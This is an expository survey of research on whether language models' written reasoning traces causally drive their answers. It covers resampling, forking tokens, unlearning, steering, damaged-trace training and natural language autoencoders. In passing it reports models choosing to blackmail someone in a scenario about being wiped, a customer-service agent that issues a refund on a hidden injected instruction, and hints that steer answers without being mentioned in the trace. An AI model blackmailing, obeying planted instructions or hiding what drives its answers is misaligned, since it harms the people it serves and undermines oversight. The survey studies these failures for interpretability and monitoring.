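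The researchers measure an idea's *resilience* by removing it repeatedly. The model regenerates the trace from the chosen sentence onward, and the researchers find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is close enough, they remove it and everything after it, then have the model continue from that point. Resilience is the number of rounds in which the idea returns. A second score, *counterfactual++ importance*, uses only the continuations in which the idea never returns.

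Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Plans were harder to remove. Under ordinary counterfactual importance, all types of sentence scored about the same. Under the corrected version, plans scored noticeably higher, while self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. Macar and colleagues conclude that the models decided on blackmail by noticing they had leverage and making a plan, and that the remarks about survival were more like rationalisations.

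The high score for plans is less informative than it looks. A model that blackmails someone usually writes down a plan first. If we keep only the continuations that never mention such a plan, we also select for continuations that don't end in blackmail, so the score would be high even if the sentence the researchers removed had made no difference. This problem doesn't explain the low score for self-preservation, which is therefore the more convincing result. But that score concerns only written remarks about survival. The emails about the wipe were still in the prompt, and a model could act on them without mentioning survival. Macar and colleagues accept that their result is not definitive evidence about the models' motives.

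The finding that models respond more to sentences they produce in context than to handwritten ones did not hold on maths problems. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. On maths problems, the figures were 9.2% for handwritten insertions and 32.3% for resampled ones. Unnatural edits may therefore be less of a problem in mathematics, perhaps because a correction to a calculation depends less on its context.

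### Single tokens that change the answer

A sentence can contain several choices, and resampling at every token shows which one changed the outcome. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) began with one answer from GPT-3.5. At each position, they tried every token that the model gave a probability of at least 5%, and had the model write 30 continuations from each. A token is a *forking token* if replacing it with a likely alternative leads to a very different outcome.

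In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the model wrote "Mia", after which nearly all continuations ended with another actress, Mia Sara. One less obvious fork occurred in a problem about electricity use, where the final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by". The text after a parenthesis tends to differ from the text after "by", even though the parenthesis itself contains no reason for either answer.

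Bigelow and colleagues tested 30 questions from each of seven tasks and used a statistical model to find sudden changes. They found at least one in 63% of answers for a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% for exam questions and 27% for grade-school maths, but none for a simple task about coin flips.

Tokens where the model is uncertain what to write next would take less compute to find, but they are often unimportant. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that the model may only be uncertain between near-equivalents such as "company" and "company's", which lead to the same answer.

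Many apparent forks are sampling noise. If half of all possible continuations end in a given answer, a sample of 30 will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, and a sample of 100 by 5. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) generated 1.77 billion tokens from two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 exam questions. The noise fell with the square root of the number of samples, as theory predicts. With hundreds of samples per position, most of the small jumps disappeared and only a few sharp changes remained.

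They use this pattern so that they need fewer samples. They first find the sharp changes, then average over neighbouring positions between them. With 30 samples at every fourth token, this was as accurate as having 3.3 times as many samples. The method did slightly worse than the raw data around the largest forks, which are often the most interesting.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, an average trace in *Thought Anchors* requires about 14,400 continuations. The 2024 study of forking tokens used about a million tokens for each answer it analysed, although those answers were short. Macar and colleagues consider this computational demand the main limitation of their approach and think it is better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works.

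### Other problems and other models

Later studies support only part of the ranking by sentence type. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) covers logic problems with premises that contradict common knowledge, such as that pigs are birds. Across 11 models, accuracy was 14 points lower on these problems than on ones that agreed with the facts. The gap fell to 7 points when the researchers first asked the model whether a statement in the problem was true, then asked it to reason in a separate prompt.

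Joishy and colleagues also measured how much each sentence affected later sentences. Under normal prompting, plans and recalled facts had the most influence, and expressions of uncertainty also had a good deal of influence. With the extra question, plans and deductions had the most influence. Joishy and colleagues think the question helps the model set its own knowledge aside. The results fit that explanation, but the extra question also changes what the model writes, and they looked at examples where it had corrected a wrong answer. The change in which sentences were influential may therefore have accompanied the improvement without causing it.

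A much larger study used a score that shows the direction of an effect. For each step in a trace, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, calculate its *advantage*:

advantage = P(original answer | trace up to and including the step) − P(original answer | trace before the step)

Du and colleagues had three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, each write 1,800 solutions to maths problems with their long "thinking" mode switched off. The smallest model also wrote some with it on. The researchers call a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points, and they estimated each probability from 50 continuations. Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential with thinking mode off, and the share was even lower with it on.

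In the smallest model's correct solutions, expressions of uncertainty were among the steps that were most often consequential, whether thinking mode was on or off. This agrees with *Thought Anchors*, but in thinking mode calculations also ranked near the top. A model this small may make more calculation mistakes, so getting a calculation right would make more difference. Du and colleagues also don't filter replacements by meaning, so they keep continuations in which only a number has changed.

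The drawback of leaving out the filter is that a sentence the model needs can have an advantage of 0. If the model writes "Each sprint is 60 metres long" every time, for example, writing it doesn't change the chance of each answer. Du and colleagues accept this and argue that such a step adds nothing to what one could already predict about the answer. Counterfactual importance is meant to measure what would happen if the model wrote something else, but when the model almost never does, there are hardly any samples to measure it from.

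The wording of a step is a poor guide to its effect. In one trace, the model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and the chance that it would reach its final answer didn't change. Later it wrote "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues had language models read whole traces and pick out the consequential steps. The best model without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, beat chance but scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the data. Training helped a lot with wrong solutions, where scores reached about half of that maximum, but with correct solutions they reached only 10% to 20%. This may be partly because wrong solutions often make their mistake in the step that states the answer, which is easy to spot. A person who marks the decisive sentences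 in a correct trace may therefore be mostly guessing.

### Resampling the steps of an agent

An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching a database or sending an email. When an agent fails, resampling can help find the step responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The harm occurs when the agent issues the refund, but the mistake was its earlier decision to do so.

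Shah has the agent choose again at one step and continue from there many times, then compares the share of bad outcomes with the original outcome. This makes harmless early steps look like causes of the bad outcome. If the agent repeats its search for the order, it also has to decide about the refund again, and this time it may decide correctly. Shah therefore blames the last step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference. *Thought Anchors* avoids the problem by comparing continuations from just before a sentence with continuations from just after it. The model makes all later choices again in both sets, so the difference between them comes from that sentence.

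When two steps cause a failure only in combination, Shah divides the blame with Shapley values. In a simulated case with a known cause, the two responsible steps received 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant one received about 0. All the validation tests used simulated cases like this, so it is unclear how well the method works on real failures. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes several related methods. One replaces a step with a feasible alternative to see whether the failure becomes a success, and another resamples the messages of one agent in a group.

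Agents are harder to study than reasoning traces because their actions change what they see next. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action a web-browsing agent had chosen and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time, and the pages it had reached shared only about half their words. Researchers can still compare how such runs end, but comparing them step by step is of little use.

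### Steering the text and explaining the answer

Resampling measures how much a sentence steers the rest of the trace, not how well it explains the answer. Sentence 13 in the binary problem had the highest counterfactual importance in its trace, and it helps explain why the model didn't answer 20, but it doesn't explain why 19 is correct. A reader who wants to check the answer needs the later calculations, which show that the number lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹.

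A cause can also affect a whole trace without giving any single sentence a high load. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B exam questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions where the hint made the suggested wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a trace that gave this answer without mentioning the hint, removed the hint from the question, and had the model continue the first part of the trace 100 times.

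The model gave the suggested answer more often as it received more of the trace. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Models that had seen a hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less often. Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*, in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. A list of the most important sentences would not show the hint's influence, because it is spread over sentences that each look reasonable.

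Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt and got a different result. They gave Qwen3-1.7B moral dilemmas, some with a suggested verdict. Without the suggestion, 58% of the model's traces contained at least one consequential step. With it, only 15% did, because the model was nearly certain to agree from the start. The two results are compatible, since a hint in the prompt can determine the answer without the trace, and the same kind of trace can still lead the model to the suggested answer after the hint is removed.

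## Changing the model instead of the text

Deleting a fact from a trace leaves it in the model. Suppose a model is asked whether Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and its trace includes a sentence identifying him as a rapper. If a researcher removes that sentence, the model may still use the fact. To find out whether the answer depends on it, the researcher has to change the model.

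### Unlearning one step

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, train a model to forget the content of a single sentence. They have the model answer a question twice, once directly and once after writing a trace, and keep the question only if the two answers agree. For each sentence of the trace, they then take a fresh copy of the model and do the following:

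1. They run five rounds of training that make the sentence's content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers) less probable. The training changes only one set of weights in each layer, where earlier work suggests that models store facts.
2. In the same training, they penalise the copy for changing its predictions on four sentences from other traces, which helps it to stay fluent.
3. They ask the copy the original question, without a trace, and check whether its answer has changed.

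If the answer changes, the sentence counts as faithful, and a trace counts as faithful if at least one of its sentences does. A finer score measures the loss of confidence:

score of a step = P(original answer | original model) − P(original answer | copy without the step)

Because the copy never sees the trace, this score measures whether the model draws on the same content when it answers directly, not the load of the written sentence. The method can therefore detect what early answering would miss in the sprint example, where the model had worked out the steps before writing them down. Tutek and colleagues used questions that depend mainly on facts, because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic.

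They tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of traces, depending on the model and the question set. For comparison, they inserted mistakes into the text of the traces, as Lanham and colleagues had done, and this changed 16% to 65% of answers. Unlearning changed answers more often than inserting mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

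The rates for whole traces are high partly because a trace has about eight sentences, and forgetting any one of them may change the answer. Forgetting a single sentence changed the answer 8% to 32% of the time. On 20 other questions from the same set, the same training changed only 0.5% to 5% of answers on average, so general damage to the model can't explain most of the effect. But the original question is closer in topic to the forgotten sentence than the other questions are. Some sentences just state the answer, and a model that has learned to avoid those words may choose another option even if its reasoning is intact.

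Stronger unlearning changed more answers, with a correlation of about 0.93. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful, but stronger unlearning also changed more answers to unrelated questions. On StrategyQA's yes/no questions, the strongest setting changed LLaMA-3-8B's answer for 97% of its traces, along with about 40% of its answers to unrelated questions. For their main results, Tutek and colleagues chose the strongest setting that left about 95% of unrelated answers unchanged.

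If the answer stays the same, the trace may still be faithful, because the training may not have removed the content or the model may have another way to reach the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore regard their rates as lower bounds, although sentences that state the answer could push the rates up. The test also works only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) keeps this restriction when it reuses the method. The restriction excludes every question where reasoning changed the model's answer, presumably the ones where the trace matters most.

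After unlearning, the models often wrote traces that argued for a different answer. GPT-4o-mini compared the old and new traces and classified 67% to 94% of cases this way. But the researchers had selected cases where the answer given after reasoning had also changed, so a high share is unsurprising.

Human readers were poor at picking out the important sentences. When 15 people rated how well 100 sentences supported the model's answer, their ratings correlated only weakly with the unlearning score (0.15).

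### Decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call a step *decorative* if it looks like reasoning but has almost no effect on the answer. To score a step, they make small random changes to its numbers and force the model to answer immediately afterwards. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

necessity = P(answer | earlier steps, step) − P(answer | earlier steps, altered step)

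sufficiency = P(answer | altered earlier steps, step) − P(answer | altered earlier steps, altered step)

score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Here "answer" means the answer the model gives after its full trace. The sufficiency term is meant to catch redundant steps, which repeat an earlier result and may matter only if that earlier copy is wrong.

A step counts as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On competition maths problems, nearly 60% of steps by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations.

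The timing of the test may explain much of this strange result. Like the forced answers in *Thought Anchors*, the test gives an early step a low score if the model would still get the problem wrong when made to answer right after it, even if the rest of the solution builds on that step. Later steps did score higher on average in Zhao and colleagues' results, as this explanation predicts.

The scores do identify text that a model can do without. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Removing the highest-scoring steps reduced accuracy quickly, though these steps tend to come late and may state the answer.

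Zhao and colleagues then changed the model's activations instead of the text, to see whether they could control the model's use of a step. They averaged the activations for high-scoring steps, subtracted the average for low-scoring ones, and pushed the activations of other steps in the direction of the difference.

For one test, they chose problems that a model had answered correctly despite an altered number in one step. If pushing that step's activations along the direction made the answer wrong, they inferred that the model had begun to use the altered step. For the reverse test, they chose problems where the altered step had misled the model, and pushed the other way. These are the shares of answers that changed as intended, at the best layer for each method:

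| Model and problems | Start using the step | Same, random direction | Stop using the step | Same, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AMC | 55.0% | 4.0% | 55.7% | 26.9% |
| Llama, AMC | 17.6% | 3.5% | 35.3% | 20.6% |
| Nemotron, AIME | 39.0% | 6.5% | 91.2% | 76.5% |

A push in a random direction often makes a model ignore a step, so this effect is apparently easy to produce. Making the model use a step requires the right direction, and the results for Qwen are hard to explain by disruption alone. However, the test counts any wrong answer as a success, even one that doesn't follow from the altered number.

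Sometimes a model wrote a correct check of its work but did not use it, and gave a wrong answer because it followed earlier mistakes. Pushing the activations of the check along the direction corrected up to 51% of these answers.

### Training on damaged traces

Researchers can make a larger change by training a model on altered traces and testing how well it solves problems. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), a different group from those behind the two erasure studies, did this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged the traces in several ways, and measured average accuracy on four sets of maths problems.

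| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct and intact | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

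Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters for learning and that the content of individual steps matters very little. The row with all digits replaced does not fit this conclusion, and the reason may be how often the correct digit still appears. If 70% of digits are replaced with random ones, a tenth of the replacements will be right by chance, so 37% of all digits are still correct, while each particular wrong digit appears only about 7% of the time. A model that learns the most common continuation will therefore still learn correct arithmetic. When every digit is random, all ten are equally common and there is no correct pattern to learn. The model seems to tolerate noise in the content as long as the correct content remains the most frequent.

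Small differences in the table also mean little. One of the four tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% after training on wrong answers amounts to three problems.

A model trained on steps with damaged structure can evidently learn the vocabulary of self-correction without learning to correct itself. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of responses began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Deleting two thirds of the steps produced a model that used 45 times as many of these reasoning words as the original but was less accurate. Models trained with steps from other problems wrote a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

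### Traces about a different problem

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result with irrelevant content. The researchers trained small models (about 380 million parameters) from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed the squares it examined, so a program could check every line.

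Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on 500,000 mazes with only the correct paths, and a second on the same mazes with correct traces as well. For a third, they shuffled the traces among the mazes, so that each correct path followed the trace of a search through a different maze. They later repeated the experiment in ordinary English with 50,000 mazes and Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on a large amount of text. The table shows the share of mazes each model solved.

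| Training | Small model, familiar mazes | Small model, long corridors | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, long corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct trace, then path | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Trace of another maze, then path | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

A trace helped the small models greatly, and it made little difference whether the trace was about the right maze. The model with swapped traces never wrote a valid search. With a second set of training mazes, which could contain loops, swapped traces led to a score of 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for correct ones.

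In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when some of the traces were swapped for the other kind and recovered when nearly all of them were. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not reliably make the traces valid. It raised the accuracy of the correct-trace model for mazes with loops from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

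Comparing the first and last rows shows that swapped traces gave Qwen3-8B no benefit. Valmeekam and colleagues describe its results as largely consistent with those for the small models, because swapped traces took it far above the 1.3% it scored on familiar mazes before training. But training on paths alone did the same, so the comparison between rows is fairer. Correct traces added 21 points on the mazes with long corridors, where the model had room to improve. On open, cave-like mazes, both kinds of trace reduced accuracy compared with paths alone, and swapped traces reduced it more. The meaning of the trace therefore seems to have mattered for the pretrained model in a way that it didn't for the small ones.

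A search of the wrong maze may help because the extra tokens give the small model room for computation in its activations. The words themselves probably carried nothing useful, since the random swapping did nothing to train the small model to put information about the current maze into its trace. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) had already shown that models trained to use meaningless filler tokens can benefit from them in place of written steps.

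But that ability depends on the training. When the training data mixed filler with traces adapted to each problem, filler gave no improvement on the longer problems. One model from this experiment scored over 95% on shorter problems with filler, but it still scored 93% with a tenth as much, so it probably made little use of the filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that the large models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 do gain a little from filler without special training.

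### Training on shorter and longer traces

In *TokenSkip*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the words that seemed least important and trained models on what remained. A small separate model, trained to imitate GPT-4's judgements of importance, ranked the tokens. Equations again tended to rank high and connectives low. One shortened trace ends "Marcus 21, Leo's age 2 x 21 = 42."

After this training, Qwen2.5-14B solved grade-school problems with an average of 181 tokens instead of 313 and lost less than 0.4 points of accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B lost more:

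| Target length | Grade-school problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, full length | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| 70% | 82.5% | 46.7% |
| 50% | 78.2% | 40.2% |

Papamichalis and Ruane found that a model did badly when it read its own traces with half the tokens missing. Training makes the clipped style familiar, so the model probably did badly partly because the text was unfamiliar. But *TokenSkip* does not show that the missing words were unnecessary in the original traces, because the model may have learned during training to do without words it used to need.

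Zhao and colleagues used their scores in a similar way. They removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from 300 traces and trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on the rest. Its traces for competition problems fell from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. Their paper reports this as a 66% reduction, but the figures give 33%. On grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. *TokenSkip*'s method, applied to the same model, shortened the competition traces less, to 686 tokens, and lowered accuracy to 84%.

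More recent work looks at unnecessary text in the training data. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) investigates whether traces are worse for training when they continue after the answer already has enough support. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* trained a model on artificial maths problems with traces that worked out every quantity, needed or not. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of the model's traces were free of unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% after standard training. When a tenth of the training traces contained only the necessary steps, the share was about three quarters. Padding in a trace may therefore be copied from the training data, which would make it a poor guide to how hard the model found the problem.

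### What a model can learn and what it does

In the maze experiments, a trace about the wrong maze works as well as a correct one, while in the earlier tests on finished traces, a single wrong number in an ordinary trace often changes the answer. These results come from different models, and their training can explain the difference. A model trained on swapped traces would make mistakes if it relied on their content, so it learns to ignore that content. When the training traces are sensible, so that "511 + 30" usually comes before "541", the model does better if it uses their content.

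The experiments on small maze models therefore show that a trace can help in ways other than through its meaning, but they don't show that DeepSeek-R1 or Claude makes no use of the meaning of its own traces. Valmeekam and colleagues accept that a trace can have a meaning people can interpret, but argue that it need not. They think any such meaning may be a coincidence, left over from the rationales in the training data, and that relying on traces for safety monitoring is unwise until there is better evidence. Their experiments are a reason to require that evidence for each model, but don't provide it for models trained differently.

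The same distinction applies to wrong digits. Li and colleagues trained a model on traces with 70% of their digits replaced, and it learned well. They did not replace digits in the traces the model then wrote, so it may still depend heavily on those digits when it solves a problem.

*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the *reasoning text*, which is what a person understands from the English, from the *reasoning tokens*, which the model uses to carry the state of a computation from one step to the next. The tokens may carry that state through their ordinary meaning, as a written subtotal does, or in some other way. Only tests on a particular model can show whether it uses the ordinary meaning.

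### When the test changes the mechanism

Tests on a particular model have their own problem, because the model may respond to the test. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, studied how gpt-oss-20b adds three-digit numbers. To add 435 to 111, the model writes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". The researchers changed a digit, for example turning the second 511 into 611, and checked whether the model then wrote 641 or 541.

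Across five kinds of step and 256 problems, the model followed the altered number only 39.3% of the time on average. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand, 44 explicitly corrected the error. The model may therefore stop relying on a step because the edit made it wrong. By the usual reasoning, which ignores this possibility, most of these steps would appear to have little influence on what comes next.

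To test this, they recorded the model's attention weights on 20 other addition problems without errors. They then forced the model to use these weights while it processed a problem with an altered number in the second addition, which kept the model from shifting its attention away from the error. As a control, they repeated the procedure with weights recorded on problems that contained an error.

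| Attention weights | Followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed, from problems with an error | 14.7% |
| Fixed, from problems without errors | 73.3% |

The control shows that fixing the weights does not by itself make the model follow the altered number. The most likely explanation is that the model normally relies on this step but uses other information when the step is edited. If so, an ordinary text edit would greatly underestimate how much the model normally relies on the step.

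A second experiment supports the same conclusion. When Kang and colleagues altered the number's activations in the middle layers instead of altering the text, the model followed the change more often. Changes in earlier or later layers mostly did not affect the output. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency, so the model cannot avoid a change made after them.

This objection applies to Zhao and colleagues' scores, which also depend on altered numbers. The model may normally use some of the steps they call decorative and disregard them only when the numbers no longer fit. The objection applies less to their pruning experiment, which removes steps without introducing wrong numbers, but a model can still work out the missing steps.

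One reply is that the objection mainly affects negative results. If a model can compensate for a change, its answer may stay the same even when the altered part matters, but a changed answer still shows that the part can make a difference. Tutek and colleagues' lower bound rests on similar reasoning. But interventions can also produce false positives. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing an activation that a model did not ordinarily use activated a dormant pathway and altered the output. Zhao and colleagues' steering could do the same when it makes a model use a step. They claim only an "existence proof" that steering can control the use of a step, and describe their scores as an approximate probe.

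Another response is to use a method that doesn't plant an error for the model to notice. Unlearning qualifies because the model answers without a reasoning trace, but the five rounds of training may change how it reaches the answer. Resampling also avoids planted errors, but it measures the effect of taking another plausible reasoning path, so it can't show what the model would do if one number in the original path were different.

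Fixing the attention weights is an intervention too, and it worked here partly because every trace had the same format, so the weights from one problem lined up with the words of another. The large effect also came from one step in an easy task, and most other steps showed weaker effects. A model that can add three-digit numbers without writing out the steps doesn't have to rely on a written step that looks wrong, but it may have to on a harder problem. Kang and colleagues still suspect that the same thing happens on harder problems, because each step of a hard problem is much easier than the whole.

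## Rebuilding an activation from its written description

When a sentence is removed from a reasoning trace, the model can often rely on the question or its own earlier work instead, so it is hard to measure how much the sentence mattered. In the natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one model, the *verbalizer*, describes an activation in English, and a second model, the *reconstructor*, has to produce the activation from that description alone. If an edit removes something the reconstructor was using, the rebuilt activation gets worse by a measurable amount.

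### The two models

Both models start as copies of the target, the model under study. The researchers record the target's activation for a single token at one layer, which is about two thirds of the way through the model in most of their Claude experiments. They scale the activation to length 1, so only its direction matters.

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that contains instructions to write four or five snippets of text describing a vector. The activation replaces a placeholder word in the prompt. The verbalizer does not receive the text that the target was processing. It samples its description at random, one token at a time, so a second run on the same activation gives different wording.

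The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the chosen one. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and the researchers take its activation at the last token. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, this activation is not yet the right kind of vector, because it comes from a model that has read a description rather than the original text. The last step therefore multiplies the activation by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector, which moves it to the region where the original activations lie.

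### A warm start on Claude's guesses

A plain copy of the target has never received one of its own later activations in place of a word. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained from plain copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They therefore began with a *warm start*. They cut off snippets of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The last feature had to describe the very end of the snippet. For a passage of Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude's list included the formal style of a chronicle and ended with the need to complete the word "Joseon".

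The verbalizer learned to write Claude's summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce that activation from the summary. Claude had seen the text but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what the target model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The summaries are short paragraphs that each begin with a topic, and this format persists through all later training.

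### Joint training and the score

After the warm start, the two models train together without any more summaries. The verbalizer describes a batch of activations, the reconstructor rebuilds them, and both models change so as to reduce the loss:

L = the average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and the double bars stand for length. If both vectors have length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. It is 0 for a perfect match, 2 for vectors at right angles and 4 for opposite ones.

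The reconstructor learns by regression, which adjusts its weights to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It generates descriptions, and training makes those that led to a smaller error more likely. Training also penalises the KL divergence between the verbalizer's word probabilities and those the warm-started verbalizer would assign, to limit how far its style drifts.

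Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (the average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that always answering with the average gives an error of 0.64, and the NLA gets the error down to 0.16. The FVE is then 1 − 0.16/0.64, or 0.75. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that ignores the description and gives the average scores 0.

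The warm start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and joint training brought the Claude NLAs to between 0.6 and 0.8. The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each gain of the same size takes several times as many steps as the one before. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

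With this set-up, any stretch of a description has a load that one can calculate directly:

load(s) = ‖h − R(z without s)‖² − ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Getting the answer takes one extra pass through the reconstructor, whereas resampling a single sentence of a reasoning trace takes about a hundred continuations.

FVE is less useful for comparing NLAs with different target models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 throughout training, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of how much they revealed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the target models themselves may explain some of this.

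### What the loss leaves out

The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text even as the FVE rose. Readable English therefore depends on the warm start and the penalty for drifting from it. The researchers had applied a logarithm to the verbalizer's reward, and informal experiments suggest that removing it makes descriptions more coherent and better written at the same FVE, but slows training.

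Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description *identifies* an activation, as a barcode identifies a tin of soup without describing the soup. They are right that the loss requires only identification. But the reconstructor has to handle activations from texts it has never seen, and it starts out as a language model that can already process English. Ordinary English is therefore probably the easiest code for the description-writing model and the reconstructor to start with, although training can lead them away from it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that a pair that starts from deliberately false summaries can reach almost the same FVE.

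*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts the difficulty in terms of readers. The score measures what the trained pair encodes, including any conventions private to it, and an outside reader may be unable to get the same information from the text. One can check this by giving the descriptions to a different reader. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answer questions using only the descriptions. Some questions were about the original text, such as its topic or tense. Others asked which of ten passages came next. A judge that could see the original text then checked each claim in the description. These are the results for four NLAs that Anthropic released:

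| Target | Questions about the text | Choice of next passage | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

So an outside reader can learn a lot from descriptions in which most claims are unsupported. The last column overstates how much is false, because it counts every claim that the text neither states nor implies, which could include a correct guess about the next word.

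Lek and colleagues also trained three NLAs themselves and tracked them during training. They compared the probability the judge assigned to the right answer when it read the matching description and when it read the description of a very similar text with a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" in place of "Alice lent Bob a book". After the warm start, this probability was typically about two to three times as high with the matching description. Within a few hundred training steps, the ratio had risen to between 3 and 11. The descriptions were therefore picking up specifics that the judge could use, not just the topic.

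Over the same training runs, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so these figures don't prove that better reconstruction requires more unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues leave the question open.

One of their examples suggests how an invented detail can help. The text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gives three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The wrong names still convey that somebody's full name has just appeared, and two of the surnames end in "ell", as the real one does. A reconstructor could get closer to the activation with these names than with no name.

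The loss can also fail to reward a description that is true and informative. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description narrows this down to east or west. The reconstructor must output a single direction, and whichever it outputs, its expected squared error is 2, the same as without the description, because the two remaining possibilities cancel out. The description therefore has no load, even though it rules out half the options. Lek and colleagues propose giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and training it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east, "east or west" helps. With this training, descriptions kept most of the gains in usefulness, while unsupported claims and writing defects grew less. It is unclear how often real activations are ambiguous in this way.

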